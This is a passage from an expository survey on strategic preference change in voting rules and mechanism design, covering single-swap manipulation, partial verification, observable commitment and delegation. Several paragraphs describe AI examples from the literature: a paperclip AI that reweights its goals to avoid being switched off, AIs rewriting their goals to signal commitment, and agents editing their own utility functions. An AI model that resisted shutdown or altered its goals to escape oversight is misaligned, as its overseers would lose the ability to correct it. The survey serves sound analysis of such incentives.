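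The third voter's new preferences are *single-dipped*, meaning that the voter has a worst point and, on either side of it, prefers sites further away. Many people feel this way about the site of a prison. Alcalde–Unzu and colleagues give the example of a dog park, which dog owners may want near them and people who dislike dogs may want far away. They cite two earlier proofs that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility returns if every voter may have any single-peaked or any single-dipped preferences. A median vote gives voters with single-peaked preferences no reason to switch to another kind, but if they switch for some other reason, later votes may include both single-peaked and single-dipped preferences.

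A strategyproof rule need not be dictatorial if the planner knows which voters are single-peaked and which are single-dipped, so that voters can lie only about where their ideal or worst point is. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show that every strategyproof rule then works in two steps. The single-peaked voters first report their ideal points, which narrows the choice to one site or two neighbouring ones. If two remain, the single-dipped voters report their worst points to help decide between them.

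This also works for voters who can really move their ideal or worst points but can't switch from one kind of preference to the other. If they can switch, the planner's rules for all the possible combinations of voters together form a single rule for the combined set of preferences. When at least three sites can win, the impossibility result implies that this larger rule is either dictatorial or gives some voter a reason to change preferences. In the second case, the change must be a switch from one kind to the other, because each of the smaller rules is strategyproof.

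### Preferences that are linear in money

Another way to restrict original preferences is to require that they be linear in money, meaning that a voter's utility is the dollar value they place on the chosen option minus what they pay. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is strategyproof for such voters. It picks the option with the highest total declared value and charges each voter the loss that their presence causes the others.

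Take the earlier example of summed utilities, and read Ann's and Bo's numbers as hundreds of dollars:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | $100 | $0 | $80 |
| Bo's value | $30 | $100 | $60 |
| Price to Ann | $70 | $0 | $40 |
| Ann's value minus the price | $30 | $0 | $40 |

Without Ann, the mechanism would choose y, which is worth $100 to Bo. The price to Ann of any other option is what Bo loses by not getting y. Option z has the highest total value, so it wins, and Ann pays $40 for a result worth $80 to her. Without payments, she gained by tripling her utilities. With payments, tripling her values makes x win. She then pays $70 and, by her original values, is $10 worse off than she was with z.

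Tripling also has a clearer meaning here. It means Ann would now pay three times as much for the same thing, and other people could notice the change in what she buys.

As with the median, only the original preferences have to meet the restriction. The price list depends on Bo alone, so whatever Ann comes to want, she will get one of the three options at its listed price. But suppose she can't raise more than $30, so her original preferences are not linear in money. If she is honest about her values, the mechanism will choose z and charge her more than she can pay. She would do better to stop caring which option wins, because the mechanism would then choose y and charge her nothing.

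A change in how somebody feels about spending can therefore cause trouble in the next vote, even if everyone's preferences were linear at first. If people could have any ranking of the combinations of option and payments, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply to those combinations as it does to candidates.

Barberà and colleagues point out that the mechanism, unlike the median, is vulnerable to groups of voters who change their preferences together. Suppose Cy and Dee each value a new park at $30, and Bo would pay $100 to prevent it. If all three report these values honestly, the park loses by $60 to $100. If Cy and Dee both come to value it at $200, the park wins by $400 to $100. Neither of them pays anything, because the other's $200 would have been enough to win. By their original values, each has gained $30.

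### Changes that a rule doesn't register

Now suppose that voters may start with any ranking but can change only how *strongly* they prefer one option to another, never the order. Then every rule that uses only rankings, such as the Borda count or plurality, is modification-proof, because the ballots stay the same and so does the outcome. Summing utilities is not modification-proof, because Ann could get x just by liking z less.

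Wojtowicz and colleagues use a similar idea for an AI model that must choose between pairs of responses on behalf of many people. The rule decides each pair by a vote that counts only which response each person prefers, so nobody can gain by exaggerating how much they care.

If voters can rearrange everything except their top choice, plurality is modification-proof, because it counts only top choices. Cleo, who ranked the candidates c, b, a, could get b elected only by putting b first, which is now ruled out. The Borda count is still vulnerable, since Voter 3 got the result it wanted by moving b down while keeping a at the top. A fixed top choice is at least conceivable in software, where a program's main goal might be protected against editing while its secondary goals are not.

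Restricting real changes does not make plurality strategyproof. If Cleo can lie, she can still vote for b while preferring c. The restriction is useful only if something else, such as a lie detector, keeps voters honest.

### One swap at a time

Perhaps the most natural limit is that preferences change only a little. Suppose each voter can make only one swap of two neighbouring options in their ranking. In the Borda election, where voter 3 ranked the options a, b, c, d, one swap produced a tie between a and b, and a second swap was needed for a to win. If ties go to b, voter 3 gains nothing from a single swap, so the limit seems to protect the rule.

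It protects the rule only from a voter who starts with that ranking. Another voter might start with a, c, b, d, the ranking that voter 3 would have after one swap. With the other ballots unchanged, a and b tie at 7 points and b wins. A single swap of b and d then lowers b to 6 points, so a wins. So the Borda count is not modification-proof even among voters who can make only one swap.

The same is true of every manipulable rule if all rankings are possible. Sato (2013), in *A sufficient condition for the equivalence of strategy-proofness and nonmanipulability*, asked whether a designer benefits if people are reluctant to tell large lies. He proved that if nobody can gain by reporting a ranking one swap away from their true one, nobody can gain by any misreport. Carroll (2012), in *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, proved this independently, and also proved it for rules that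 use lotteries. Both also proved it for single-peaked rankings.

Carroll's proof follows a straight line from the voter's original utilities $u$ to the utilities $v$ that it might adopt. Points along the line have the form $u_k = (1-\alpha_k)u + \alpha_k v$, where $\alpha_k$ rises from 0 to 1. If $v$ is suitably chosen, the ranking changes by one swap at a time along the way. Let $L_k$ be the outcome, possibly a lottery, that the rule gives a voter at point $k$, and let $u \cdot L$ be the expected utility of $L$ according to $u$. If single swaps never pay, then

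$$u_k \cdot L_k \ge u_k \cdot L_{k+1} \quad \text{and} \quad u_{k+1} \cdot L_{k+1} \ge u_{k+1} \cdot L_k.$$

The first inequality means that a voter at point $k$ doesn't gain by moving on, and the second that a voter at point $k+1$ doesn't gain by moving back. Multiplying the first by $\alpha_{k+1}$ and the second by $\alpha_k$ and adding them gives

$$(\alpha_{k+1} - \alpha_k)(u \cdot L_k - u \cdot L_{k+1}) \ge 0.$$

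So no step along the line is a gain by the *original* utilities either. The whole move from $u$ to $v$ is the sum of these steps, so it isn't a gain.

The proof depends on both inequalities, so it assumes that if one voter can make a swap, a voter on the other side can make the reverse swap. It does not apply if, for example, voters can lose a taste but never regain it.

Together with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the result means that any non-dictatorial rule that meets the theorem's conditions gives some voter, at some profile, a reason to swap two neighbouring options. Carroll also concludes that a rule isn't safe from easy manipulation just because finding a useful lie takes too much computation in the worst case. A voter ranking m options has only m − 1 such swaps to try, and in at least some elections one of them will work.

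Allowing only small changes can really restrict voters if they can hold only certain rankings. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025) discusses the "circular domain", in which the options a, b, c and d are placed around a circle. Each voter ranks a favourite first, then the rest in order around the circle, in either direction. This allows eight rankings, such as a, b, c, d and a, d, c, b. Swapping two adjacent options in one of these rankings never produces another of the eight, so voters who can make only one such swap and must stay within the domain can't change at all. Every rule is therefore modification-proof for them, although only dictatorships are strategyproof on this domain if a unanimous favourite has to win.

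Both the original and the changed rankings have to belong to the set. Suppose voters 1 and 2 have the ranking b, a, d, c and voter 3 has a, b, c, d, all in the circular domain. Under the Borda count, b beats a by 8 points to 7. If voter 3 can leave the domain by swapping b and c, then a and b tie at 7, and a coin toss to break the tie gives voter 3 an even chance of getting their favourite, a.

Panda and colleagues also found a two-part condition that a set of rankings must meet for resistance to single swaps to force dictatorship. First, a voter must be able to get from any ranking in the set to any other through single swaps that stay within the set. Second, from any ranking, such swaps must let the voter replace the favourite with at least two different options, possibly after swaps lower in the ranking. If a set fails either part, some non-dictatorial rule that always elects a unanimous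 favourite resists single swaps. Single-peaked rankings fail the second part, because a voter whose ideal point is at the end of the road can replace it only with the neighbouring point. The set of all rankings meets both parts, as does the combination of single-peaked and single-dipped rankings on the same road.

### Partial verification

Economists studied such limits before anyone applied them to small swaps. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) considers an agent whose true type determines which messages it can send. This is called *partial verification* because someone can rule out some false reports but not all. In an example that Kephart and Conitzer mention, a user of an online system can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. The same mathematics describes an agent that can adopt only some preferences and then reports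 them honestly.

Green and Laffont asked when the revelation principle survives such limits. Their answer is the *nested range condition*. If an agent with preferences P can adopt Q, and an agent with preferences Q can adopt S, then the agent with P must be able to adopt S as well:

$$Q \in R(P) \text{ and } S \in R(Q) \implies S \in R(P)$$

It matches Kephart's condition for rules without payments when every change is either free or impossible. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes a setting that satisfies this condition, where agents can hide good evidence about their projects but can't fabricate any. Someone with three pieces of evidence can show only two, someone with two can show only one, and someone with three can also show only one.

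Voters who can make only one swap do not satisfy the condition. A voter with the ranking a, b, c, d can reach a, c, b, d, and a voter who starts there can reach a, c, d, b, but that ranking is two swaps from the first voter's and so out of the first voter's reach. A designer might therefore achieve more with a rule that gives some voters a reason to change their preferences. This is compatible with Carroll's result, which covers only rules under which everyone does best by voting honestly and keeping their original preferences.

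The society wanted to admit devoted and interested applicants, but not indifferent ones. If applicants can become more committed by only one level, admitting everyone who is at least interested would also let in the indifferent, who can become interested. Admitting only the devoted still gives the society the members it wanted, because interested applicants can become devoted and indifferent ones can't.

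According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), finding the best rule of this kind is NP-hard whenever the revelation principle fails, even with just two outcomes and agents who all want the same one. Payments complicate the theory. In *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”* (2011), Auletta, Penna and colleagues acknowledged a mistake in extending the nested range condition to preferences that are linear in money. Some designers would rather use verification to avoid payments, and *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) offers a general method for working out what they have to assume about verification in a given setting.

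### Chains of changes

The nested range condition requires reach to be transitive, meaning that an agent that can go from P to Q, and from Q to S, can also go from P to S. Two separate steps may not get the agent from P to S, because it will have preferences Q when it decides whether to take the second step, and may decide against it.

This makes no difference if the original agent can arrange both steps in advance, for example by running a program that makes all the changes before its new preferences can interfere. The agent's reachable set then includes every ranking that such a chain of swaps can produce. With enough swaps, it includes all rankings, since any ranking of four options is at most six swaps from any other.

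If the agent makes a new decision at each step, the chain may still succeed. In the Borda election with ties going to b, voter 3 could first move to a, c, b, d. Voter 3 would still prefer a to b, and so would have a reason to make the second swap and get a elected. The society's indifferent applicants could likewise become interested and then devoted, if they still wanted to join after the first step. Admitting only the devoted would no longer keep them out.

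In other cases the agent halfway along would refuse to go on. Carroll gives an example with three rankings, which we can read as one voter's choice while the other ballots stay fixed:

| Voter's ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a or b with probability 1/4 each, c with probability 1/2 |
| b, a, c, d | b or c with probability 1/2 each |
| d, b, a, c | a or d with probability 1/2 each |

Suppose the voter starts with the first ranking and values a at 1, b at 0.2, c at 0.1 and d at 0. Its present result is worth 0.35, and the result for the third ranking would be worth 0.5, so it would like to jump straight to that ranking. If it has to go through the second ranking, it will stop there, because a voter with that ranking prefers b to a and c to d, and so prefers an even chance of b or c to an even chance of a or d. The result for the second ranking is worth only 0.15 by the voter's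 original values, so if it foresees this it will keep the first ranking. The rule therefore resists a voter who moves one step at a time, but not one who can jump or bind itself to continue.

When all rankings are possible and voters can make swaps in either direction, the same rules are modification-proof whether or not voters can chain swaps together, because Carroll's and Sato's theorems imply that a rule safe from every single swap is also safe from longer changes. Chains still affect what happens to voters under rules that are not safe.

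For example, suppose the road has no ends and the three voters choose the mean of their ideal points once a year. The voter at 9 can move its ideal point by at most 1 before each vote, and the others stay at 2 and 5. In the first year it adopts 10, and the mean rises from 5.33 to 5.67. The next year it wants the mean to be closer to 10, so it adopts 11. In the eleventh year its ideal point is 20 and the mean is 9, its original ideal point. But it now wants 20, so it keeps moving. By the twenty-second year its ideal point is 31 and the mean is 12.67, as far above 9 as the original mean was below it. After that, every result is worse by the voter's original preferences than if it had never changed them.

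A long chain of changes can also turn out well for the original goal. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a story about an AI that at first cares only about paperclips. To avoid being switched off, it gives half the weight in its goals to what its programmers want. Later it divides the weight equally among paperclips, its programmers and humanity. It then makes many more changes to compete with other AIs, until only a small percentage of the weight remains on paperclips. By then it has so many resources that it still devotes an enormous amount to making them.

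## When others can see the change

The derivation for free changes assumed that nobody acts on knowing that a voter's preferences have changed. If people can see the change, other voters may give way to that voter or work against them, and officials may punish the change.

### Why a secret change can pay in an election

Miller and colleagues hold that changing one's goals will usually be beneficial only if others can at least partly observe them. Voting is an exception because the voting rule receives the new ranking on the ballot. In the Borda election, voter 3 could change its ranking in complete secrecy and still get candidate a elected.

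A secret change works less well in a market. In the earlier example of two firms, the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Suppose the owner of the first firm comes to care about its size as well as its profit, and acts as if a unit cost only 3/8.

| First owner | First firm's output | Rival's output | First firm's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
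| Changed, and the rival knows | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Changed in secret | 0.229 | 0.167 | 0.024 |

A rival that knows about the change cuts its output, as before. If the rival doesn't know, its output stays the same and the first firm merely produces too much.

With its original preferences, the owner could already choose any output and had picked the best reply to the rival, so a secret change of preferences could only make things worse. Voter 3 lacked this freedom if a lie detector or its conscience kept it from casting the ballot a, c, d, b unless its preferences had really changed.

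*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows how common it is to gain from a change that others can see. A distorted goal affects a player directly, through the player's own actions, and indirectly, through the reactions of others. Near the best action, a small deviation barely lowers the player's payoff, so the indirect effect is larger. If the first owner acts as if costs were lower by a small amount t, the firm loses t²/4 when the change is secret and gains t/18 − 2t²/9 when the rival knows. For t = 0.01, the loss is 0.000025 and the gain is about 0.0005.

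Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion to a player's preferences, some amount of it benefits the player. The distortion might be altruism, spite or a concern for status. In some games the helpful amount is negative, so a little spite helps where altruism would not. Their proof requires actions that can vary continuously, such as output levels, so it doesn't cover ranked ballots.

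### When other voters find out

Voter 3 would rather keep its change secret. Suppose voter 1, who ranks the options b, a, c, d, hears about it before the vote. Voter 1 can move a to the bottom of its own ballot, either by lying or by really changing its preferences too. The points are then 6 for b, 5 each for a and c, and 2 for d, so b wins after all. Voter 3 cannot counter this, because it already gives a as many points as it can and b as few as it can. But if voter 2 also puts a last, b and c tie at 6, even though all three voters originally ranked c third.

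In other elections, the change works only if others see it. Let Ada, Ben and Cleo vote by plurality again, with ties going to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Ada ranks the options a, b, c and votes for a. Ben now ranks them b, c, a, and Cleo ranks them c, b, a. Both like a least, but they can defeat it only by voting for the same option:

| | Ben votes for b | Ben votes for c |
|---|---|---|
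| Cleo votes for b | b wins | a wins |
| Cleo votes for c | a wins | c wins |

Suppose Cleo comes to prefer a to b, so that her ranking is c, a, b, and lets Ben see this. He knows that she will never vote for b. If he votes for b, a wins, so he votes for c, and Cleo gets her original favourite. She votes for c, as she would have if voting honestly before the change, so she gains only through the change's effect on Ben. If he fails to notice it, he may go on voting for b in the hope that she will give in, and a wins. The same happens if he has made himself equally stubborn about b.

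Cleo would do even better if she could convince Ben that she had changed when she hadn't, since she would keep her old preferences for later. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to anticipate such tricks and look for evidence that is hard to fake. An AI that wants others to believe in its new goals might therefore rewrite its code to make those goals easier for them to read.

An agent may even want its enemies to see its preferences change. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents and visibly comes to hate green paperclips. The hostile agents then make green paperclips to hurt it, so more paperclips get made, as it originally wanted.

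Visible changes can also undermine a strategyproof rule, because strategyproofness protects against a change only while the other ballots stay the same. In the earlier example of random dictatorship, two voters each valued their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.8. The draw was worth 0.5 to each, and neither gained by coming to rank the compromise first while the other stayed the same. Suppose one voter now visibly adopts a conditional preference, ranking the compromise first if the other voter does and keeping the old favourite on top otherwise. The other voter can then get 0.8 by coming to rank the compromise first, or 0.5 by staying the same. Both end up with 0.8, so the first voter gains by changing, and random dictatorship is no longer modification-proof.

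Here the lack of protection benefits everyone. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves a general result of this kind for players who act through hired agents. If everyone knows the agents' contracts, any outcome where no player can be made better off without making another worse off can become the only equilibrium outcome.

### Delegates with hidden contracts

Hiring a delegate with different goals is much like changing one's own, except that the employer keeps the original preferences and can judge the result by them. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hiring a delegate doesn't change which outcomes are Nash equilibria if nobody else can see the contract. The argument assumes everybody knows that some contract would solve the usual problems between employer and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions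 fail, a hidden contract can work as a commitment. The two firms have only one equilibrium, so under Katz's conditions their owners could not gain by hiring managers on secret contracts.

In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) consider an intermediate case in which others can see that a delegate exists but not what the delegate's contract rewards. In their example, player 1 offers player 2 either $1 or $5 out of $6. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would accept $1, so player 1 offers $1.

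Player 2 could instead hire a tough delegate, whose contract pays her only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. If player 1 knows this, he offers $5, and player 2 gains as long as the delegate costs less than $4 in all. But if player 1 can't see the contract, the delegate might be weak and paid for accepting any offer. If he offers $1, he gets $5 from a weak delegate and nothing from a tough one, while if he offers $5, he gets $1 from either. So he offers $1 unless he is at least 80 percent sure the delegate is tough. In one type of equilibrium he is less sure than that and player 2 hires nobody, while in another he is sure enough and player 2 hires a tough delegate.

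Koçkesen and Ok find the first type implausible. Nobody would pay a weak delegate to accept a dollar they could accept themselves for free, so player 1 should infer that a delegate who has been hired is tough. They prove a version of this for a large class of games, provided that hiring is cheap enough and nobody renegotiates the contract later. A change of preferences that takes effort might reveal its direction in the same way. If Ben knows only that Cleo made an effort to change her preferences, he can ask which change would have been worth the effort.

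But people do not always reason like this. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people play a similar game, in which one person proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. When the responder used a delegate and the proposer could not observe the terms, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a harsh offer. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also conclude that the benefits depend on whether the delegate receives incentives or instructions, whether the players may meet again, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

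### Representatives unlike their voters

Citizens do something close to self-modification when they elect a representative whose views differ from their own because that person will get more for them. *Strategic delegation and voting rules* (Harstad, 2010) shows that the legislature's voting rule determines in which direction the representative's views will differ from the citizens' own.

Harstad (2008) set out the model in a working paper of the same title. Each of many districts sends a delegate to decide on a public project, and everyone can see how much each delegate values it. The delegates who like the project most form a majority coalition, because they need the least compensation for supporting it. The coalition taxes the districts outside it up to a fixed limit, and its members bargain over payments among themselves. The bargaining leaves all members equally well off, judged by their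 own values, except that whoever proposes first has an advantage.

Suppose half the districts make a majority, the tax limit is 2, and coalition members value the project at 3 on average. If we ignore the first proposer's advantage, each member ends up with 5. A district that values the project at 3 can then expect the following:

| Delegate | Payment | Worth to the district |
|---|---|---|
| Values the project at 3, in the coalition | receives 2 | 5 |
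| Values the project at 2, in the coalition | receives 3 | 6 |
| Outside the coalition | pays 2 | 1 |

The reluctant delegate gets a better deal but is less likely to get into the coalition. If every delegate who values the project at less than 2.5 stays outside, the district loses 4 by sending the reluctant one.

A larger majority requirement leads districts to choose more reluctant delegates. If a majority requires three quarters of the districts, the coalition can tax only the remaining quarter and has to share the money among more members. Each member gets about 0.67 from these taxes instead of 2, so being in the coalition matters less, and any given delegate is more likely to be in it anyway. A smaller majority requirement, or a higher limit on what the coalition can take from the minority, favours enthusiastic delegates.

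Without strategic delegation, unanimity would be the best rule in this model, because any smaller coalition ignores the costs to the minority and approves too many projects. But unanimity gives districts a reason to send delegates who are too reluctant to approve projects, so worthwhile ones fail. When the best requirement is less than unanimity, districts still choose somewhat reluctant delegates, and this reluctance offsets the coalition's tendency to approve too many projects. The rule is not modification-proof, and its good results depend on the voters' bias, much as Beth's best rule for buying produce depended on Pam's dyes.

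Harstad suggests that this may explain why the Council of the European Union, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, seems more attached to the status quo than the Parliament is, which decides by simple majority. The two bodies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Harstad also considers delegates with other duties, such as ministers who also make local decisions. A district that picks a biased minister then suffers from the bias at home. The more local decisions the minister makes, the less biased a minister the district will choose, and if the harm from bias is great enough, unanimity becomes the best rule again. Voter 3 faced the same kind of harm when it had to live with its new ranking after the election.

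### Unreliable evidence of a change

Others will usually have some evidence of a change but won't be certain of it. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the second player observes can remove the whole advantage of moving first.

Suppose, in the example of the two firms, that the rival receives a report on whether the first firm's owner has changed, and that the report is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the rival is certain that the owner has not changed, it will dismiss any report to the contrary as a mistake, so the owner gains nothing by changing. If the rival is certain that the owner *has* changed, it will cut its output to 0.125 regardless of the report. The first firm then earns 0.035 if its owner stays the same and only 0.031 if its owner changes, so the owner will not change and the rival is wrong. In the only equilibrium without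 randomising, therefore, the owner doesn't change, even though the report is rarely wrong.

The argument is fragile because it depends on the rival being certain. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, point out that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomise and the result is close to the one with perfect observation if the noise is small. If the owner changes most of the time but not always, the rival is uncertain and can learn from the report. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied the quality of the signal in an experiment with four versions of a game like Bagwell's, and found no support for his prediction among experienced players. So a visible change can probably still be useful when the error rate is small.

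Research on how preferences evolve raises a similar issue. In these models, preferences become more common when the people who have them do well, not because anyone chooses them. If people meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, evolution tends to favour those who simply maximise their own payoffs. Heifetz and colleagues show by example that other preferences can survive when people observe them with some noise.

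Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found in 2007 that a signal that fully reveals the other player's preferences may upset an otherwise stable equilibrium, however rarely players receive it. For example, people with a new kind of preference might recognise each other and cooperate in the few encounters where they receive the signal, while doing as well as everyone else in all the others. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that signals that reveal almost nothing don't have this effect, however often players receive them, as long as any player who deviated from the equilibrium would be strictly worse off.

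### What an official can do

An official who can read only a voter's present goals cannot prevent strategic changes, and neither can a lie detector. Publishing the official's findings before the vote may make matters worse, because it gives Cleo an easy way to prove to Ben that she will never vote for b.

The official can do more with evidence that a change took place, even without knowing what the voter used to want. For a software voter, this evidence could come from a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its stored goals. The official records the fingerprint when the voter registers and computes it again on election day. If the two differ, somebody has edited the goals, although the official can't tell from the fingerprints how.

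Voters might also supply such evidence themselves. Those who had not changed would want to prove it, and the official could then suspect anyone who stayed silent. Miller and colleagues illustrate this effect, called *unraveling*, with an AI that defends a castle and is known to be unable to lie. The AI will tell a possible attacker if the walls are strong, so its silence reveals that they are weak.

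Suppose the official detects a change with probability $q$, cancels the changed voter's ballot and imposes a penalty $F$. Let $g$ be what the voter gains if nobody notices, with both $g$ and $F$ measured by its original preferences. In the Borda election, the other two ballots alone elect b by 6 points to 4, so a voter 3 whose ballot is cancelled gets the same result as if it had voted honestly. Changing is not worthwhile if

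$$(1-q)\,g - qF \le 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q \ge \frac{g}{g+F}.$$

Voter 3 gains 0.4 by changing its preferences. If the penalty is 1, the official has to detect the change with a probability of at least 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, to deter it. If the change itself also makes the voter worse off by 0.1, about 0.21 is enough. Without that loss, if the official can fine the voter but not cancel the ballot, the required probability rises to 0.4, because the voter keeps its gain even when caught. A penalty below 0.4 would then not deter the voter even if detection were certain.

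If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, no voter can gain more than 1. A penalty of 1 and a detection probability of one half then make the Borda count modification-proof. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the official uses information that is not on the ballots. Some other rules need a larger penalty. Under instant runoff, a voter can sometimes get a better result by not voting than by voting honestly, so cancelling the ballot may help that voter. A penalty of 2 is enough even then.

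As with costs of changing, a fixed penalty will not deter voters who care enough about the outcome. If voter 3 stood to gain 4 instead of 0.4, a penalty of 1 would deter them only if the probability of detection were at least 0.8.

The penalty also has to be bad according to the voter's *original* preferences. A ban from future elections may not be, because the changed voter would have used those votes to pursue its new goals. Before changing, the voter might even welcome the ban. It would see the ban as a loss only if it planned to change back, or if its new goals would still lead it to vote mostly as before.

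### Innocent changes

Most people who change their minds before an election do so because they have heard a good argument or learned something about a candidate, not because they want to manipulate the result. A program that learns may also change its goals slightly with every lesson, and its fingerprint would change each time. An official who sees only that a voter's preferences have changed will punish these voters along with the manipulators.

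The official can choose between frequent mild penalties and rare harsh ones. Each row below is just enough to deter voter 3 from changing to gain 0.4:

| Penalty | Detection probability needed | Average penalty for an innocent change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.38 |

Mild penalties harm innocent voters less on average, but the official then cancels four out of five of their ballots. With the harshest penalty, nearly all innocent voters get to vote, but the few whom the official catches suffer badly.

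False alarms about voters who haven't changed at all also weaken the deterrent, because staying the same no longer guarantees safety. If the official wrongly flags unchanged voters with probability $r$, the detection probability has to be at least

$$q \ge \frac{g + rF}{g+F},$$

assuming that an unchanged voter loses nothing but the penalty when the official cancels its ballot, as in the Borda election. With a penalty of 1 and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the requirement for voter 3 rises from 0.29 to 0.32.

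If the penalty deters everyone who would change their preferences for strategic reasons, the only voters who still change are innocent. The official then has good reason to be lenient, and a strategic voter who foresees this will change after all. The threat works only if the official is bound to carry it out, the same problem the AI had with its promise to Alice.

Even if the penalty is credible, voters who may lose their ballot for changing their minds have a reason to avoid debates, news and anything else that might persuade them. The official could exempt changes made before anyone knew the options, since those are harder to aim at a particular result. But voters learn most of what they know about candidates later, when someone who doesn't know their earlier preferences can't tell innocent changes from strategic ones.

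## Whether to count the preferences held before the change or after it

An official who can prove that voter 3 changed its ranking could count the ranking it held before the change. Voter 3 could still vote, and the official wouldn't have to punish it.

Original preferences can play two parts in an election. A voter uses them to decide whether a change is worth making, and the rule might use them to pick the winner. So far, the voters have used their original preferences and the rules have not. Voter 3 gained 0.4 by its original values because the Borda count used its changed ranking. The impossibility for free changes depends on both halves of this arrangement:

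| | Rule counts changed rankings | Rule counts original rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Voters judge by original preferences | Under the theorem's conditions, every non-dictatorial rule gives some voter a reason to change | No voter has a reason to change |
| Voters judge by changed preferences | Voters can gain by changing the winner or by coming to like it | Voters can gain only by coming to like the winner |

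### Voters who judge by their new preferences

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that chooses at every step both an action and the utility function it will have next. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. A *realistic* agent scores every step by the function it has now, and foresees that its later self will act on whatever function it adopts. At step $t$ they add up, respectively,

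$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k),$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, utilities run from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that assigns everything a utility of 1. In one example, an agent rewarded for winning at chess finds a bug that lets it edit its own utility function. A hedonistic agent uses the bug and no longer needs to win, but a realistic agent leaves the function alone because a later self that was content with any move would win fewer games.

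Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal plan makes only harmless changes to itself. Voter 3 also judges by its original ranking, but it changes that ranking. This is possible because the proof assumes that the environment's responses don't depend on how the agent has modified itself. An election with a lie detector violates this assumption, because the winner depends on which ranking the voter really has.

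Would it help if voters were hedonistic? Suppose each voter's utilities run from 0 for its last choice to 1 for its favourite. Voter 3 can still move b to the bottom of its ranking, and a is then worth 1 to it by both its old and new values. But now it could do just as well by coming to like b best.

Even a strategyproof voting rule gives hedonistic voters a reason to change their preferences. Under such a rule, the winner still wins if a voter moves it to the top of their ballot, so any voter whose favourite lost can gain by coming to like the winner. This is true even of a dictatorship, where the other voters can come to like the dictator's choice.

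One voter who does this does no harm, since the winner stays the same. If everybody does it, the election may no longer reflect what any voter originally wanted. In the Borda election, all three voters originally ranked d last. If they all came to rank it first, d would win, and none could do better by changing again because each would already have their favourite.

### Paying for a change and then enjoying it

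Economists study a less extreme case, called an *investment*, in which people judge the outcome by their new preferences but pay for the change. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charged Ann for the loss she caused Bo, handles investments well.

Ann valued x at $100 and z at $80. The mechanism chose z and charged her $40, which left her $40 ahead. Suppose she can take lessons that raise the value of x to her to $130. The mechanism then chooses x at a price of $70, and she is $60 ahead, minus the cost of the lessons. So the lessons are worth taking if they cost less than $20. They also raise the total value of the chosen option by $20, from $140 to $160. By her original values, however, she would be only $30 ahead even if the lessons were free.

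Both figures are $20 because Ann, after paying for Bo's loss, always keeps the total value minus the $100 that Bo could have had without her. So anything that raises the total by more than it costs also benefits her. Rogerson showed in 1992 that a single bidder's investment is profitable under this mechanism if and only if it raises total welfare, as *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2023) explains.

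Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015), in *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, show that strategyproofness is also necessary. A mechanism that chooses the best outcome for the values people have at the time leads them to invest efficiently beforehand if and only if it is strategyproof. If it falls slightly short of strategyproofness, investment falls correspondingly short of efficiency. In *Investment Incentives in Labor Market Matching* (2014), the same economists apply the idea to workers who acquire skills before looking for a job. They find that the stable matching that is best for workers gives them an incentive to train by nearly the efficient amount.

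*Efficient Investments in the Implementation Problem* (Tomoeda, 2019) gives an example of what can go wrong without strategyproofness. A city has room for a baseball field or a soccer field, and the fans must spend money on equipment and coaching to get the most out of either. The baseball fans would do best to spend 1.5, which makes their field worth 3 to them. The soccer fans would do best to spend 1, which makes theirs worth 2. After these costs, the baseball field is worth 1.5 and the soccer field 1, so the city should build the baseball field.

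But suppose the soccer fans spend their money before the city decides. That cost is now in the past, so their field is worth 2 from here on, compared with 1.5 for the other. If the city builds whichever field is worth more and charges nobody, it will build the soccer field. The soccer fans then gain 1 instead of nothing, and the city as a whole gains 1 instead of 1.5. With Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, the soccer fans would have to pay 1.5 for their field and would lose 0.5 overall, so they wouldn't spend the money early.

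If people can invest both before and after the decision, Tomoeda finds that a weaker condition than strategyproofness is enough. Let $u_i$ be a person's original values, $\tilde u_i$ the changed ones, $x$ and $t$ the outcome and payment without the change, and $x'$ and $t'$ those with it. A mechanism is *commitment-proof* if

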